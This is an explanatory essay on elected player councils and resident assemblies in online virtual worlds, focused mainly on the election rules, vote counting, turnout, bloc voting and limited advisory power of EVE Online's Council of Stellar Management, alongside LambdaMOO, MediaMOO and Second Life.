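# Elected player councils and resident assemblies in online virtual worlds

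## Who controls a virtual world, and what residents can be given

An elected player council is a group that the players of an online world choose to represent them to the company that runs it. Resident assemblies do much the same in worlds that are not games. Since the early 1990s, a few worlds have gone further and let the people in them vote on rules or judge one another's disputes. In almost every case, a company or a few administrators kept control of the servers and could therefore disregard whatever the residents decided. People disagree about whether such a body can hold real power, and some of the firmest doubters have built virtual worlds themselves.

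### Three worlds

*Virtual Worldliness* (Bartle, 2004) defines a virtual world as a persistent, computer-mediated environment in which many players can act on their surroundings and on each other. Persistent means that the world continues to exist when any one visitor leaves. Persistence makes politics possible because residents, meaning anyone with an account who plays or lives in the world, soon have property, neighbours and grievances. A resident who builds a house and logs off expects to find it there the next day.

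Richard Bartle helped write the first such world, a text game called MUD ("multi-user dungeon"). Roy Trubshaw began it at Essex University in the autumn of 1979 and Bartle took over the following summer, according to Stanford University's *The History of LambdaMoo*. It ran only at night, when the university's computer had spare processing time.

LambdaMOO, which Pavel Curtis created in 1990, is a world of the same kind. It ran on a computer at Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto, according to the essay *help manners*. Its rooms were written descriptions modelled on Curtis's house, and residents could program additions to them. The administrators, known as wizards, had full access to the database and code, though from the end of 1992 they tried to leave social questions to the residents.

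EVE Online, open since 2003, is a game of trade and war among spaceships in which all the players share a single universe. Ireland (2013), in *"Democracy" in a Virtual World*, an anthropology thesis based on a year of playing and interviewing, reported 500,000 subscriptions but warned that many players hold several accounts. The Nosy Gamer's *Beginning 2026 In EVE Online With Metrics And A Winter Nexus Patch* (2026) forecast that an average of more than 24,000 accounts would be logged in at any moment over the year. The Reykjavik company that runs EVE was called CCP Games until May 2026, when it separated from its owner, Pearl Abyss, in a $120 million deal and became Fenris Creations. Its new owners are senior managers and long-term investors, with Google holding a minority stake (Fenris Creations, 2026). The company averaged 167 positions in Iceland and 87 in Britain in 2025, and on November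 30, 2026 it announced 25 job cuts in Reykjavik, according to The Nosy Gamer's *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026). Since 2008, EVE's players have elected a Council of Stellar Management, or CSM, to advise the company.

Second Life, which the American company Linden Lab opened in 2003, has no goal or score. Residents build nearly everything in it and sell much of it to each other. This economy is worth about $650 million a year, according to GamesBeat's *Linden Lab has spent $1.3B building Second Life*. Linden Lab employs around 160 people, and the average user has been there for about 14 years. In 2004, a group of residents founded the Confederation of Democratic Simulators (CDS) to govern themselves on land inside Second Life.

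### Code, accounts and contract

The operator of a virtual world is whoever controls its servers, code and accounts. Bartle (2006), in *Why Governments aren't Gods and Gods aren't Governments*, points out that an operator that wants to stop theft has two options. It can ban theft in the licence agreement that every player accepts and then punish thieves, much as a state enforces a law. Or it can write the software so that nobody can pick up an object that belongs to someone else. The second method needs no separate enforcement, and states have no equivalent.

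*Virtual Liberty* (Balkin, 2004) divides the operator's means of control into the same two categories, code and contract. The operator can use code to reshape the landscape, give powers to some people and take them from others, remove anyone, and watch people unseen.

Everything a resident has in a virtual world depends on their account. An older Second Life agreement let Linden Lab close an account "for any reason or no reason", a phrase that drew criticism in MCV's *Second Life ripe for revolution*. When CCP moved against outside betting services, it threatened offenders with action against their accounts and confiscation of their game money and assets, in its notice *End User License Agreement changes coming with EVE Online* (2016). A player on the EVE Online forums (2016) spotted a clause that let CCP close all the accounts of anyone inactive for 90 days, and asked what counted as activity.

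The contract also determines what a resident owns, which is less than the word "land" suggests. Under the terms in *Terms of Service Archive/Through 6 May 2013*, Linden Lab licensed virtual land and the local currency to residents. It could change the agreement by giving notice, though material changes took effect only after thirty days. It could also shut down the whole world without liability, a provision that Engadget's *The Virtual Whirl* (2010) described as strange.

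Bartle concluded that operators resemble gods more than governments. They punish without trial, exile people and destroy property, and any government that did so as freely would face condemnation. But Bartle held that gods differ in kind from governments because their subjects cannot depose them and they cannot give up their powers. Timothy Burke argued instead, in *Play of State*, that operators act as the state. In his view, when one operator forbids the sale of game characters on eBay and another permits it, each is making law for its own society.

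The two accounts describe the same powers, and for most purposes little turns on the label. Bartle's claim that an operator cannot give up power does matter here, though, and it seems too strong. An operator that promises to obey a vote can still break the promise, certainly. It can also sign an enforceable contract, or give the servers away. Bartle allows for something close to this in the same paper, which floats the idea of a world run as a co-operative, where players elect their gods under real-world contract law. (Bartle worries that an elected god could still rewrite the world to drive off the opposition before any court had time to act.)

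Courts set some limits on what operators can do. Marc Bragg, a Second Life resident, used a software flaw to buy virtual land far below its market price, and Linden Lab seized the land and closed his account. A commentary from York University called his case weak because he had agreed to the terms of service, but he sued anyway. Linden Lab asked for private arbitration, and the court refused even though the terms called for it. Koster, in *TOSes in trouble?*, thought the ruling had serious implications for how virtual worlds do business. Free-speech law has offered residents less protection. When Goldman wrote *Speech Showdowns at the Virtual Corral*, American courts had uniformly held that the First Amendment does not bind private online providers as it binds the state.

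The leverage residents have left is their money. In *Horses and the user-governed world*, game designer Raph Koster compared a world's operator and its residents to two men and a horse. One man owns the horse, the stable and a gun. The other rents the horse, and his rent pays for its feed. The renter's only weapon is to stop paying and let the horse starve, while the owner can lock the stable or shoot. Koster guesses that most quarrels end with the owner finding another renter.

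Leaving also gets harder with time, as Balkin noted, because people put effort into a place and into their identity there. A resident who leaves Second Life after 14 years gives up a great deal. An operator has little reason to heed one resident's threat to leave but more reason to heed several thousand at once, which a council might at least be able to organise.

### Six degrees of power

Within those limits an operator can grant residents very different things, and the word "council" covers all of them. Imagine a world whose operator plans a monthly tax on land, payable in the world's own currency, to pry empty plots loose from speculators. The residents have an elected council. What it can do about the tax depends on which of these powers it holds:

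1. To be heard. The council may tell the operator that the tax will ruin people who keep large public gardens. The operator listens, or appears to, and then does as it likes.
2. To be told in advance. The operator shows the council its plan a month before the announcement, while changing the rate is still cheap. It may well ask members to sign a non-disclosure agreement first, a contract that forbids them to reveal what they learn, in which case they cannot ask their own voters about the tax.
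3. To put a matter on the agenda. The council can make the operator take up and answer a proposal it did not ask for, such as an exemption for small plots. The answer may be no.
4. To block. The tax cannot start without the council's consent. A council with this power can stop a bad tax, but it cannot obtain a better one, and nothing prevents the operator from raising the same sum through a fee on something else.
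5. To decide. The council, or a vote of all residents, settles whether there will be a tax and at what rate, and the operator has promised to carry out the result. This is a binding vote. The operator's programmers still have to do the work.
6. To carry out the decision itself. The council's treasurer starts or stops collecting the tax without asking anyone, because the council has the server access, the money or the legal title that the job requires. This is the power of execution.

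The first three degrees together give residents advisory power. The operator must hear them, and perhaps give them notice and a reply, but doesn't have to do what they ask. Many worlds offer the lowest degree without elections. Linden Lab, for example, holds regular user group meetings, and the one on Second Life's web services is open to anyone interested in those services, according to modemworld.me's *November 2026 SL Web User Group Summary* (2026).

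A council that has one power on the list does not necessarily have the lower-numbered ones. A council with a veto but no right to early notice might first hear of the land tax after the operator has programmed it, announced it and budgeted for the revenue. Vetoing the tax at that point would mean a fight with the operator.

Execution is also easy to misidentify. Bartle describes worlds whose software gives an elected tax collector a command that no other player can use. Whoever wrote the command can delete it, so it falls short of the sixth degree, even though it ordinarily works the same way. In a serious dispute with the operator, the council could rely only on things the operator couldn't control, such as money in the council's own bank account or a server it owned.

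### Why an operator would share any of this

Koster saw no really good reason for administrators to share power, and expected many to shut down their world first, because the public associates it with their name. Some have shared power anyway. LambdaMOO's administrators, called wizards, did so largely to reduce their workload, since residents who settle their own disputes save them work. The wizards had tried registration, blacklists and temporary suspensions, but still could not keep up with regulating a growing population.

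In *Phantoms, Crashers, and Harassers*, Hobson (2020) used VRChat, a virtual-reality platform, to argue that communities that moderate themselves last longer and cooperate more. The evidence is three case studies and one observer's time on the platform, without a comparison group, so it shows that self-moderation can work but gives little indication of how often it does.

Operators also listen to players because they are bad at predicting what players will do. Hobson recounts how the designers of Habitat, a graphical world that Lucasfilm released in 1986, built a treasure hunt to occupy everyone for days. One person solved it in eight hours, before other players had started. CCP's chief executive, Hilmar Pétursson, hoped that EVE's council would help developers find the causes of problems. Balkin observed that designers often listen to players simply to keep them happy and paying.

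Pétursson also had a more pressing reason for the council, which followed a scandal over a developer who had favoured one group of players. Denials were not working. Pétursson said that EVE was "an emerging nation" and that a government accused of corruption cannot just keep denying it.

What an operator needs to grant depends on its motive. An operator that wants to reduce its own workload has to let residents make decisions and, preferably, carry them out. For one that wants feedback, the third degree is enough. The degree needed to earn trust is harder to determine because it depends on what residents will believe.

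### The charge of public relations

Efforts to restore trust can also serve as publicity. Ireland found that many EVE players at first took the council for a publicity stunt, and they had grounds to, since CCP could accept or reject the council's advice without explaining itself. The same suspicion applies well beyond EVE, because a council costs little, brings good press, gives angry people somewhere to complain, and commits the operator to nothing. Bartle went further, writing that "a deity with a parliament is still a deity" and calling the power given to residents illusory even in LambdaMOO, where their votes were supposed to count.

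An operator's willingness to lose money by following a council is evidence that the council has some power and is not just a showpiece. The operator of the imaginary world might, for example, drop the land tax because the council objects, even though it has already budgeted for the revenue. Or a vote might go against the operator on a question where it stands to lose money, and its programmers might then carry out the result. Agreement between council and operator proves very little, because even an operator that cares only about appearances will take advice that costs it nothing.

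Even a costly reversal by the company does not by itself show that an elected council has influence. Hobson recounts a dispute in Second Life, similar to the imaginary one, in which Linden Lab penalised residents for building too much until a protest that became known as the "tax revolt" persuaded it to stop. The protest succeeded without an elected council. When a council and an angry crowd push for the same change, the council deserves credit only for what the crowd could not have done alone.

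Observers can also underestimate a council's influence. If a council hears of the tax early and persuades the operator to drop it, the public sees no trace of this, and nondisclosure agreements may prevent members from mentioning it. To outsiders, the council would seem never to have won anything. Meeting minutes and accounts from developers who attended are therefore better evidence of influence than a count of public victories.

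Promises need the same care, because most are easy to keep at first. At the end of 1992 Curtis conceded still having a finger "on the boot button", but assured LambdaMOO's residents that they had nothing to fear from it for the foreseeable future. That assurance was easy to keep until the residents voted for something the wizards did not want.

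## How representatives are chosen

An operator that sets up a council also writes its election rules, which considerably affect who gets elected. EVE Online's operator has held 21 elections for the Council of Stellar Management since 2008 and has changed the number of seats, the length of the term, how it counts votes and which accounts may vote.

### From a plain vote to ranked ballots

The first council had nine seats. According to Ireland, members served six-month terms at first, and CCP later lengthened the term to a year. Candidates had to disclose their real names because CCP flew the winners to Reykjavik for meetings and could not guarantee their anonymity on the trip. CCP's *CSM5 Election* lists each winner's real name and country beside the character's name.

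Before 2013, each account cast one vote for one candidate. The fourteen candidates with the most votes won places, some as full members who went to Reykjavik and the rest as alternates, according to The Nosy Gamer (2018).

A plain vote wastes a lot of votes when there are many seats. In 2012 the leading candidate, a player known as The Mittani, received 10,058 votes, while the last of the fourteen winners received 1,282, according to CCP's *CSM 7*. The Mittani's surplus votes helped nobody else. If the same voters had split evenly among four candidates, each would have received about 2,514 votes and won a seat, assuming everyone else voted as they did. But to split votes evenly, organisers must tell each voter which candidate to pick, and a group that overestimates its own size may divide its votes among too many candidates and win nothing.

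The strongest voting groups in EVE Online came from null-sec, the outer regions of the game's map, where there are no police and alliances of players fight over territory. Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) reported that these alliances had won several seats through organised voting.

In *CSM8 Election Statistics*, CCP tried to measure how many votes were wasted in the 2012 election. Of the 59,109 votes cast, 14,813 went to candidates who finished outside the top fourteen, and another 26,348 went to winners who would have kept a place without them. Only about 30% of votes therefore affected who got in. The same calculation for just the top seven places, which many people saw as the ones that mattered, gave 53%.

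In 2013 CCP switched to the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and a vote that one candidate cannot use passes to the next name on the ballot. By CCP's count, 85.1% of votes now helped elect someone. This figure is not quite comparable with the older ones because it includes fractions of votes that ended up with a voter's fifth or ninth choice. But CCP's breakdown by rank suggests the difference is small, since first choices accounted for 60% of the voting strength and second choices for another 25%.

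The council still had fourteen members in 2016, as CCP's *CSM 11 Election Results* shows. It later shrank to ten, and since 2024 CCP has also appointed two members. CCP's *The Council of Stellar Management* sets out the current rules. A term lasts about twelve months, and a member who has served three terms must sit out a year before returning. If a member resigns, CCP may offer the seat to the losing candidates, starting with the one who survived longest in the count.

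### Who may vote and who may stand

Each eligible account has a vote, so a player with five eligible accounts has five votes. In 2025 an account could vote if it had a paid subscription and had been active for at least 60 days, according to CCP's *CSM 20 Cast Your Vote Now*. The minimum age in 2015 was 30 days, according to CCP's *In Celebration Of CSM X!*. wilhelm2451 (2026) pointed out in *Friday EVE Online Bullet Points about the Next Expansion, CSM21 Voting* that even a player with modest ambitions may have two accounts, because owning one of the largest ships requires a second.

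EVE's free accounts cannot vote because, according to *Timeline for CSM 14 Election*, anyone could create them in bulk to rig the result. Requiring a paid account for each vote is a crude defence against fraud. It also lets influence grow with spending, though less directly than in the Confederation of Democratic Simulators, which has tied votes to land, or in worlds that weight votes by tokens.

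Standing for election is easier than voting in one respect, because free accounts qualify. CCP's *CSM 20* requires an account more than 60 days old and a record of following the licence agreement and terms of service. CCP screens every applicant and may reject any with violations on record. In 2013 it went further, reserving the right in *CSM8* to turn down any candidate for "extra-ordinary reasons", which it promised to publish. The size of the field suggests that CCP doesn't reject candidates often. The blogger wilhelm2451 (2026), in *The Road to CSM21*, called the bar for candidates "extremely low".

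In 2026, applications ran from September 17 to October 2, and the company announced 54 candidates on October 6. One dropped out, and voting on the other 53 ran from October 22 to November 3. Unaligned voters therefore had about four weeks between the announcement and the close of voting to assess several dozen candidates they did not know.

### How the count works

CCP uses a version of the single transferable vote called the Wright system. Each voter ranks up to ten candidates. CCP first calculates the Droop quota, the number of votes that guarantees a seat, by dividing the number of valid ballots by one more than the number of seats, rounding down, and adding one. With ten seats, this is the smallest whole number of votes that ten candidates can each reach but eleven cannot.

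A candidate who reaches the quota wins provisionally and keeps only as much of each ballot's value as the quota requires. The rest passes to the next candidate on the ballot. If seats remain empty after all surpluses have been transferred, the program removes the candidate with the fewest votes and restarts the count with every ballot at full value. It then discards ballots that list no remaining candidates and recalculates the quota from the rest.

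The Nosy Gamer illustrates the procedure with an invented election in which 1,800 ballots fill four seats and the quota is 361 votes. Goonswarm, EVE's best-organised voting alliance, casts 650 identical ballots that rank a player called Aryth first and another called Innominate second. Aryth is elected with 361 votes, and the other 289 go to Innominate, who had no first-choice votes and is now 72 short of the quota.

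The program then removes the weakest candidate three times, restarting after each removal. By the fourth round, 230 ballots from players in high-sec, the policed centre of the map, have run out of names because those voters could name only three candidates. With 1,570 ballots left, the quota falls to 315. Aryth now transfers 335 votes instead of 289, and Innominate wins with 20 votes to spare.

In this example, Goonswarm wins half the seats with 36% of the votes and no outside support. It wins its second seat because high-sec voters ranked only a few candidates on their ballots.

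Short ballots also waste much of a vote's value in real elections. According to CCP's figures for 2013, ballots naming one candidate left 52% of their value unused on average, while ballots with all fourteen places filled left less than 1% unused. A third of voters filled every place that year. By 2021 more than half did, according to The Nosy Gamer's *Fun Facts About CSM 16 Election Results* (2021), though the ballot was by then shorter and easier to complete.

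### Goonswarm's third seat in 2026

The election of November 2026 drew 32,675 votes for ten seats. Dividing by eleven and rounding up gives a quota of 2,971.

The figure of 2,971 is best read as an upper limit, and the true quota was probably somewhat lower. In 2022, when voters cast 30,814 ballots, the same calculation gives 2,802, but Imperium News' *CSM 17 Results Announced* reported an opening quota of 2,661 from CCP's broadcast. One candidate won in the first round with 2,798 votes, which would meet the reported quota but not the calculated one. The opening quota apparently excluded about 1,500 ballots. The quota also falls during a count. In 2013 it should have started at 3,314, and it ended at 3,106.

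wilhelm2451 (2026), in *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives*, reports that 6,470 accounts cast Goonswarm's recommended ballot. (The blogger belongs to the alliance and was surprised that so many members had managed to follow instructions.) They made up 19.8% of the vote, or about 2.2 quotas, and by simple proportion they had earned two seats. Goonswarm won three. Zintage Enaka and hyprviper1 got in during the first round, and Sopleb followed in round 22.

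Suppose that 6,470 ballots had ranked Zintage Enaka, hyprviper1 and Sopleb first, in that order, and that nobody else had voted for them. Zintage Enaka would have kept 2,971 votes and passed on 3,499, leaving each ballot worth 54% of a vote. hyprviper1 would also have kept 2,971, leaving only 528 votes for Sopleb, or 8% of a vote from each ballot.

A falling quota would have helped, because the first two winners would have kept less and Sopleb would have needed less. Each drop of one vote in the quota cuts the shortfall by three:

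| Quota | Left for Sopleb after two seats | Votes needed from other ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 2,971 | 528 | 2,443 |
| 2,800 | 870 | 1,930 |
| 2,700 | 1,070 | 1,630 |
| 2,600 | 1,270 | 1,330 |

The identical ballots could have filled three seats on their own only if the quota had fallen to 2,156. That would have required nearly 9,000 ballots to run out of names by round 22, which is hard to believe. Voters who did not cast the recommended ballot must therefore have supplied well over a thousand votes. Some were presumably Goonswarm members who had changed the recommended order or added a friend. Others may have belonged to allied groups or supported one of the 21 candidates whom the program had removed by then.

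A vote from outside the alliance for Zintage Enaka would have worked just as well as one for Sopleb, because the alliance's own ballots would then have kept more of their value for the third candidate.

CCP's breakdown of the 2013 election shows this happening. A bloc of 3,964 accounts cast identical ballots headed by a candidate called mynnna. The bloc had enough votes for one seat and a little over a quarter of another, but it helped elect four candidates, with much of the support coming from other voters. Since mynnna was also popular outside the bloc, electing mynnna used only 44% of each of the bloc's ballots. Another 39% went to the second name, Kesper North. The program then skipped one candidate who had already lost and another who had already won, and gave 16% to Sala Cameron, the fifth name. The last 1% went to James Arget, the fourteenth name.

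Smaller blocs depended on other voters even more in 2026. Fraternity, another null-sec alliance, had 2,029 accounts on its recommended ballot, about two-thirds of a quota, and its candidate was elected in round 41. Brave Collective's 1,081 accounts were little more than a third of a quota, and its candidate won in round 42. The last three winners, two from high-sec and one from the wormholes (remote systems that players reach through shifting passages), were all elected in round 43, when eleven candidates remained for the ten seats.

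### Turnout

The vote totals below come from The Nosy Gamer for the elections up to 2021 and from wilhelm2451 for those since.

| Year | Council | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | CSM5 | 39,433 |
| 2011 | CSM6 | 49,096 |
| 2012 | CSM7 | 59,109 |
| 2013 | CSM8 | 49,702 |
| 2020 | CSM15 | 36,120 |
| 2021 | CSM16 | 38,086 |
| 2022 | CSM17 | 30,814 |
| 2023 | CSM18 | 47,155 |
| 2024 | CSM19 | 35,701 |
| 2025 | CSM20 | 49,870 |
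| 2026 | CSM21 | 32,675 |

The vote total has never returned to its 2012 peak. CCP's *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025) called the 2025 turnout the second highest on record. CCP gave a free ship to every account that voted that year. The gift may have attracted voters with little interest in the council, and it rewarded players with several accounts for voting with all of them. The total fell by a third the following year.

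Vote totals are a poor measure of what share of players took part. For the 2012 election, CCP also reported that 16.63% of eligible accounts voted, which implies an electorate of about 355,000. Its 2025 announcement gave no turnout rate. The 2026 vote would be about 9% of an electorate the size of 2012's, but this comparison is rough because EVE has since introduced free accounts and raised the minimum age for voting. wilhelm2451's impression was that most players ignore the election.

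### Bloc voting

Low turnout helps organised groups. Null-sec blocs won seven of the ten seats in 2021, according to The Nosy Gamer's *Council Of Stellar Management 16 Election Results* (2021). In 2026, null-sec alliances won six seats. Ballots recommended by Goonswarm, Fraternity and Brave made up 29% of the vote that year, and the three alliances took half of the elected seats.

Critics can fairly call this capture, because when 6,470 accounts enter the same names in the same order, whoever drew up the list did most of the choosing. A member who wins this way has more reason to worry about staying on next year's list than about players elsewhere. Copying out a ballot also conflicts with the council's original purpose, because it involves no argument. Ireland describes the CSM as a design for deliberative democracy, in which players argue their way towards a consensus and representatives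 carry it to the developers.

The EVE Online players with the most cause to complain live in high-security space. According to The Nosy Gamer, they are splintered and mostly apathetic, and in a typical election they have no agreed list of candidates and can name few of those running. Someone who mines asteroids alone for an hour in the evening has no alliance to explain which of 53 candidates understands mining.

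On the other hand, the owners of those 6,470 accounts paid a subscription for each one and took the trouble to vote. Goonswarm's proportional share entitled it to two of its three seats, and it needed other people's votes to win the third. The count does not favour null-sec as such, because wormhole players could pool their votes in the same way. In The Nosy Gamer's example, supporters of two wormhole candidates promise to rank each other's favourite second, and their shared votes elect one of the two. The plain vote arguably favoured a disciplined bloc more, since The Mittani's supporters, who cast 17% of the vote in 2012, could have won four of the fourteen seats if they had divided their votes well.

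The second argument seems better as far as the count goes. Voters who rank ten people have almost all of their vote used, whether or not an alliance wrote the list, and the rules do not prevent high-sec players from publishing their own list. But the count cannot change which accounts vote, and alliances are far better than anyone else at getting accounts to vote. A council chosen by a small, organised minority can still give good advice about the game, but it has a weak claim to speak for the players.

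Low turnout matters more for an advisory council than it might for a parliament, because a company that dislikes the council's advice can cite the turnout as a reason to ignore it. wilhelm2451 complains that CCP has "a long history of simply ignoring the null sec reps". If that is true, a seat may carry less influence when a null sec bloc holds it.

### The company's two picks

Since 2024 CCP has chosen two extra members from the candidates who finished eleventh to twentieth. It said in 2025 that the purpose was to "round out areas of expertise". An election can easily leave gaps in expertise, because ten popular generalists might know little about the game's markets, for example, and a specialist with a few hundred supporters has no chance of reaching a quota.

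One of the 2026 picks, Limited Liability, had campaigned on economics. The other, Switch 4, had campaigned on low-sec, the thinly policed zone between high-sec and null-sec, and on the organised warfare there. The company was then partway through three successive expansions about both, so a member who knew the area well would be useful to its developers. The blogger wilhelm2451 suspected another motive, that the company wanted an ally for changes that weaken null-sec, and thought that the system also lets it "find people who will echo the points they have already decided on". wilhelm2451 has a stake in the matter as a member of Goonswarm, but both explanations fit the facts, and an outsider has no obvious way to decide between them.

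Under this rule, the company can choose any two of the ten candidates who finished eleventh to twentieth, and it need not prefer those who came closest to winning. After the 2024 count, CCP passed over the four candidates who finished eleventh to fourteenth and chose youngpuke2 and Drake Iddon. EVE Ref's *CSM 19* lists the round in which each candidate was eliminated, and ranking them in reverse order of elimination puts these two fifteenth and twentieth.

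The order of elimination is a poor ranking of support, so this is less of a snub than it looks. A count for twelve seats would have had a lower quota and different transfers, so the last candidate eliminated in a count for ten would not necessarily have won one of the two extra seats. Still, CCP could have run the count for twelve if it had wanted voters to fill those seats.

Two members out of twelve can change the range of opinion that developers hear, but they cannot dominate the council. Because the council is only advisory, they also have no binding vote to swing. Their presence does make it easier for the company to say that the council was divided over an unpopular plan, which is an advantage when the other ten members are hostile.

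CCP's picks are easy to check. In 2025 it published all the ballots and the counting script, so anyone could rerun the election and see whom the company had passed over. Its other powers over membership are harder to follow from outside. CCP screens candidates before the public sees a list, and it may dismiss a sitting member for breaching the code of conduct or the non-disclosure agreement. In a dispute over a leak, CCP would judge whether the member had breached an agreement to which it is itself a party.

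### Councils chosen in other ways

Some operators appoint representatives instead of holding elections. Blizzard, the American company behind the fantasy game World of Warcraft, appoints the members of its World of Warcraft Community Council. Appointment avoids voting blocs and low turnout, and it lets the company seek out kinds of players an election would miss, such as people with disabilities or those who play alone. But appointed members can't claim a mandate from other players. They can give developers their views on a change, which developers can weigh like any other informed opinion.

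EVE's operator has a second such body in EVE Frontier, a newer game set in a separate universe. EVE Frontier's *Conclave of Luminaries* describes the Conclave as "a player representation group", which could mean either an elected council or an appointed one. The difference matters mainly in disputes with the company, when an elected member can threaten to go back to the voters but an appointed member can only resign.

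MediaMOO, a text world for people who study media, had a council of six representatives whom members elected by continuous ballot. In this kind of ballot, voters can change their choice at any time instead of waiting for an election day, and a representative who loses enough support loses the seat. Amy Bruckman, then a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, opened MediaMOO in January 1993. It had about 1,000 members from 30 countries, all using their real names. The members had argued for months about whether the programmers or the community should govern. According to the moderator's introduction in MIT Communications Forum's *Democracy in Cyberspace* (1994), Bruckman grew impatient with the debate and set up the council.

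In principle, this system looks more responsive than anything CCP has tried. Members could remove a councillor who ignored them within days, whereas an EVE player who regrets a vote must wait a year. The electorate was small and educated, and had no anonymous accounts. One of the six councillors, Randy Farmer, had helped to build Habitat and had more experience of virtual communities than almost anyone.

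The experiment began in November 1993 and was over by September 1994. Bruckman described it in "Lessons from a Failed Political Experiment", a talk for MIT's *Virtue and Virtuality* (1996). She said it had produced a year of increasingly bitter arguments over trivial issues, with no real benefit to the community. Her summary suggests that one cause was that nobody had clearly defined the councillors' responsibilities or the extent of their authority. The system's founders had left the councillors and members to work these out in discussion.

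Bruckman had hoped that representatives would do better than the direct democracy she had watched fail at LambdaMOO. But members who objected to a councillor's decision could also argue that the councillor had no right to make it, and no document defined the councillors' powers. The old quarrel about who should govern MediaMOO therefore continued inside the council. The continuous ballot may have made things worse, since councillors who can lose their seats at any moment find it hard to settle anything. However, this is a single case described by its founder, so the effect of the ballot cannot be separated from the effect of leaving the councillors' powers undefined.

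Candidates for EVE's council know the limits of the job before they apply. CCP's rules define the council's purpose as to "advise and assist", and describe the meetings, confidential briefings and yearly trip to Iceland in some detail.

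## How EVE Online's council advises the company

EVE Online's council grew out of a cheating scandal inside the company. In June 2006, a CCP developer known as T20 improperly obtained six blueprints, which let players manufacture goods in the game. T20 confessed in *On Recent Allegations* (2007) that five were for ammunition and the sixth was for the Sabre, a warship. T20 played as a member of Band of Brothers, one of the game's strongest alliances, and Ireland reports that other players accused him of giving the blueprints to a group within it. Some believed the profits had helped pay for the war that destroyed a rival alliance, Ascendant Frontier.

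According to The Escapist, a player called Kugutsumen, who infiltrated other groups' message boards for payment in game money, found evidence of the affair while reading private messages between the alliance's directors. He published it, and CCP banned him from the game and deleted forum threads on the subject.

CCP had known for months. In *The Commitment*, chief executive Pétursson, writing as CCP Hellmar (2007), admitted that a routine check of developers' accounts had uncovered the case the previous summer. Managers had treated it more leniently than usual. Dismissal was the normal penalty, but T20 did not appear to have lost his job, according to Shacknews' *EVE Online Dev Responds to Accusations, Admits Fault* (2007). Players reckoned that the blueprints had stayed in the game for eight months. Five years later, Ireland heard a veteran player tell newcomers that the blueprints had mattered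 less than how CCP handled them.

### From auditors to advisers

CCP first tried to police itself through an Internal Affairs division, which it began building in January 2007. In February, *CCP's Director of Internal Affairs* (CCP Arkanon, 2007) introduced the division's head, who had worked in customer support since before the game opened. According to The Escapist's *JumpGate*, the head's job was to monitor staff accounts and report anything that needed attention. Developers could still play, because Pétursson believed nobody could build such a world without living in it.

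On May 25 a new set of allegations spread from the forums to the gaming press. Four days later CCP Arkanon (2007), in *IA investigation update*, announced that three investigations had ended and promised to "show these allegations for what they truly are". Players who distrusted CCP had little reason to be reassured, since the investigators were colleagues of the people under suspicion.

In June, Pétursson told The New York Times that CCP would hold elections and bring the winners to Iceland. A company representative told the newspaper that members would be able to inspect every part of the company. Thomas Malaby, an anthropologist who later supervised Ireland's thesis, described the planned council on the blog Terra Nova (2007) as an oversight committee that could visit CCP's offices and "audit" its operations.

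The council that CCP set up was much weaker. A reader's comment on Koster's *Eve Online's great experiment* quotes the company's announcement, which ruled out "any formal power within CCP" and described the council as a channel of communication. Such a council passes on what players and the company choose to share, whereas auditors decide what to inspect and report what they find. Players who had followed the news in June 2007 could reasonably feel that CCP had promised them auditors and had not provided them.

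CCP's acting community manager, Valery Massey, had started an earlier council soon after the game opened in 2003, but it failed. The candidates were too alike, CCP gave it too little time, and nobody had set out how the council and the company would negotiate. A developer told Ireland that there had been plenty of talk but no way to turn it into action.

Pétur Jóhannes Óskarsson, a CCP researcher with a background in political science, got the job of designing a better one. He also wrote a master's dissertation on the council. In his 25-page founding document, known as the White Paper, he argued that players needed "a larger role in exerting influence on the legislative powers of CCP". By "legislative powers" he meant the company's control over the code. Players reviewed a draft at the company's 2007 convention and objected mainly to the word "democracy", because a democracy implies power.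 Óskarsson agreed that the council had none. He told this story in a conference talk that Nutt (2009) reported in *GDC Austin*, and said that players accepted the arrangement once CCP had made the council's lack of power clear.

### How a proposal reached the developers

Under the first councils, a proposal began as a thread in the Assembly Hall, a section of EVE's official forums. It had to stay there for seven days so other players could argue about it before the council voted. The rules included a way to force members to take up a topic they had ignored. Proposals that passed went to the summit in Reykjavik, and Pétursson thought setting the agenda for this meeting was the council's greatest power in its early days.

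The Escapist reported from the first summit, held over three days in 2008. The nine members sat along one side of a long table, across from a group of CCP employees. A moderator from the University of Iceland, who had also worked as a diplomat, sat at the head. The members had chosen to propose many small changes to the game's menus and windows, because these would help the most players whatever side they were on.

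CCP's designers were openly disappointed. Noah Ward, the lead designer, wanted council members to say where the game should be in a year and leave the details to the company. Members also had complaints. Alison Wheeler, an executive at a consulting firm, noticed that designers were reluctant to say whether a proposal was feasible. Valentijn Geirnaert, a computer science student, said the council could tell players frankly that CCP would not commit to any deadlines.

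The procedure probably caused the disappointment. Nine people from rival alliances and different parts of the game had to agree on a list within about a month of their election. They could agree on small fixes, but strategic questions, such as whether the game should favour large alliances, would have divided them.

Proposals from the council then joined the development backlog, the list of work waiting until a team has time for it. One of Ireland's sources said a proposal could wait 18 months before anyone began work on it. Council terms lasted six months at the time, so the members who made the proposal could have finished their term long before work began.

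Accounts differ widely on how many proposals made it through the backlog. In September 2009 Óskarsson said the council had raised more than 200 topics, 75 were in the development pipeline, and 60% of what it had raised was already in the game. Another source told Ireland that at one point the council had submitted over 150 issues and CCP had dealt with "maybe 10".

If the 60% refers to all 200 topics, CCP had delivered about 120 of them within sixteen months of the first election, which is very hard to reconcile with an 18-month wait. If it refers to the 75 in the pipeline, CCP had delivered 45, still more than four times the other source's count. The two sources may have been describing different dates. Óskarsson was also presenting his own design to an industry audience, while Ireland's source was explaining why players had lost patience. A figure near the lower end seems more likely to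 reflect what players noticed, since turnout had fallen to 7.36% by the fourth election.

### Why the sixth council stopped voting

The sixth council, which took office in 2011, replaced its weekly meetings and votes on proposals with a permanent Skype channel shared with CCP's developers, including EVE's senior producer. In *The Politics of Creative Ownership* (Thomsen, 2011), CCP researcher John Turbefield described the channel as a mixture of business and banter that taught members how the company worked from day to day.

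Members had good reasons for the change. A successful vote only added to the backlog, while a conversation with a designer could affect a plan the designer was still writing. The Assembly Hall had also misled many players into thinking that CCP would have to act on any proposal that won a vote. The forum was a poor guide to opinion, too, because alliances could steer long threads when few readers looked beyond the opening post and the number of replies. Many of the council members Ireland spoke to had stopped reading it and asked players to write to them directly.

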